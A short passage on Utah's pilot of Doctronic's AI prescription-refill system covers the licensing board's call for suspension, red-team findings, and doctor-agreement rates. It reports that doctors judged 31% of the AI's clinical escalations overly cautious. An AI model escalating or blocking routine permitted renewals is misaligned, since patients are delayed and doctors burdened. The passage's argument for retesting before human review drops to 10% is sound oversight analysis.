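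In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the state's pilot program to be suspended immediately. It objected mainly that the state hadn't consulted it and that every renewal needs a medical reassessment. Cabrera (2026), in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, reports that state officials acknowledged the red-team findings but refused to suspend the pilot, because a doctor still had to approve each renewal and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

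Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in that first phase seven months after launch, but doesn't attribute this to the red team. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. Agreement rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two doctors approved it, but adding a second opinion this way can only raise the total. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommendations, although the state has begun an independent review.

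Doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. The state should repeat both the ethical red-team tests and the functional tests on any retuned version before the second phase, when doctors will check only 10% of cases.
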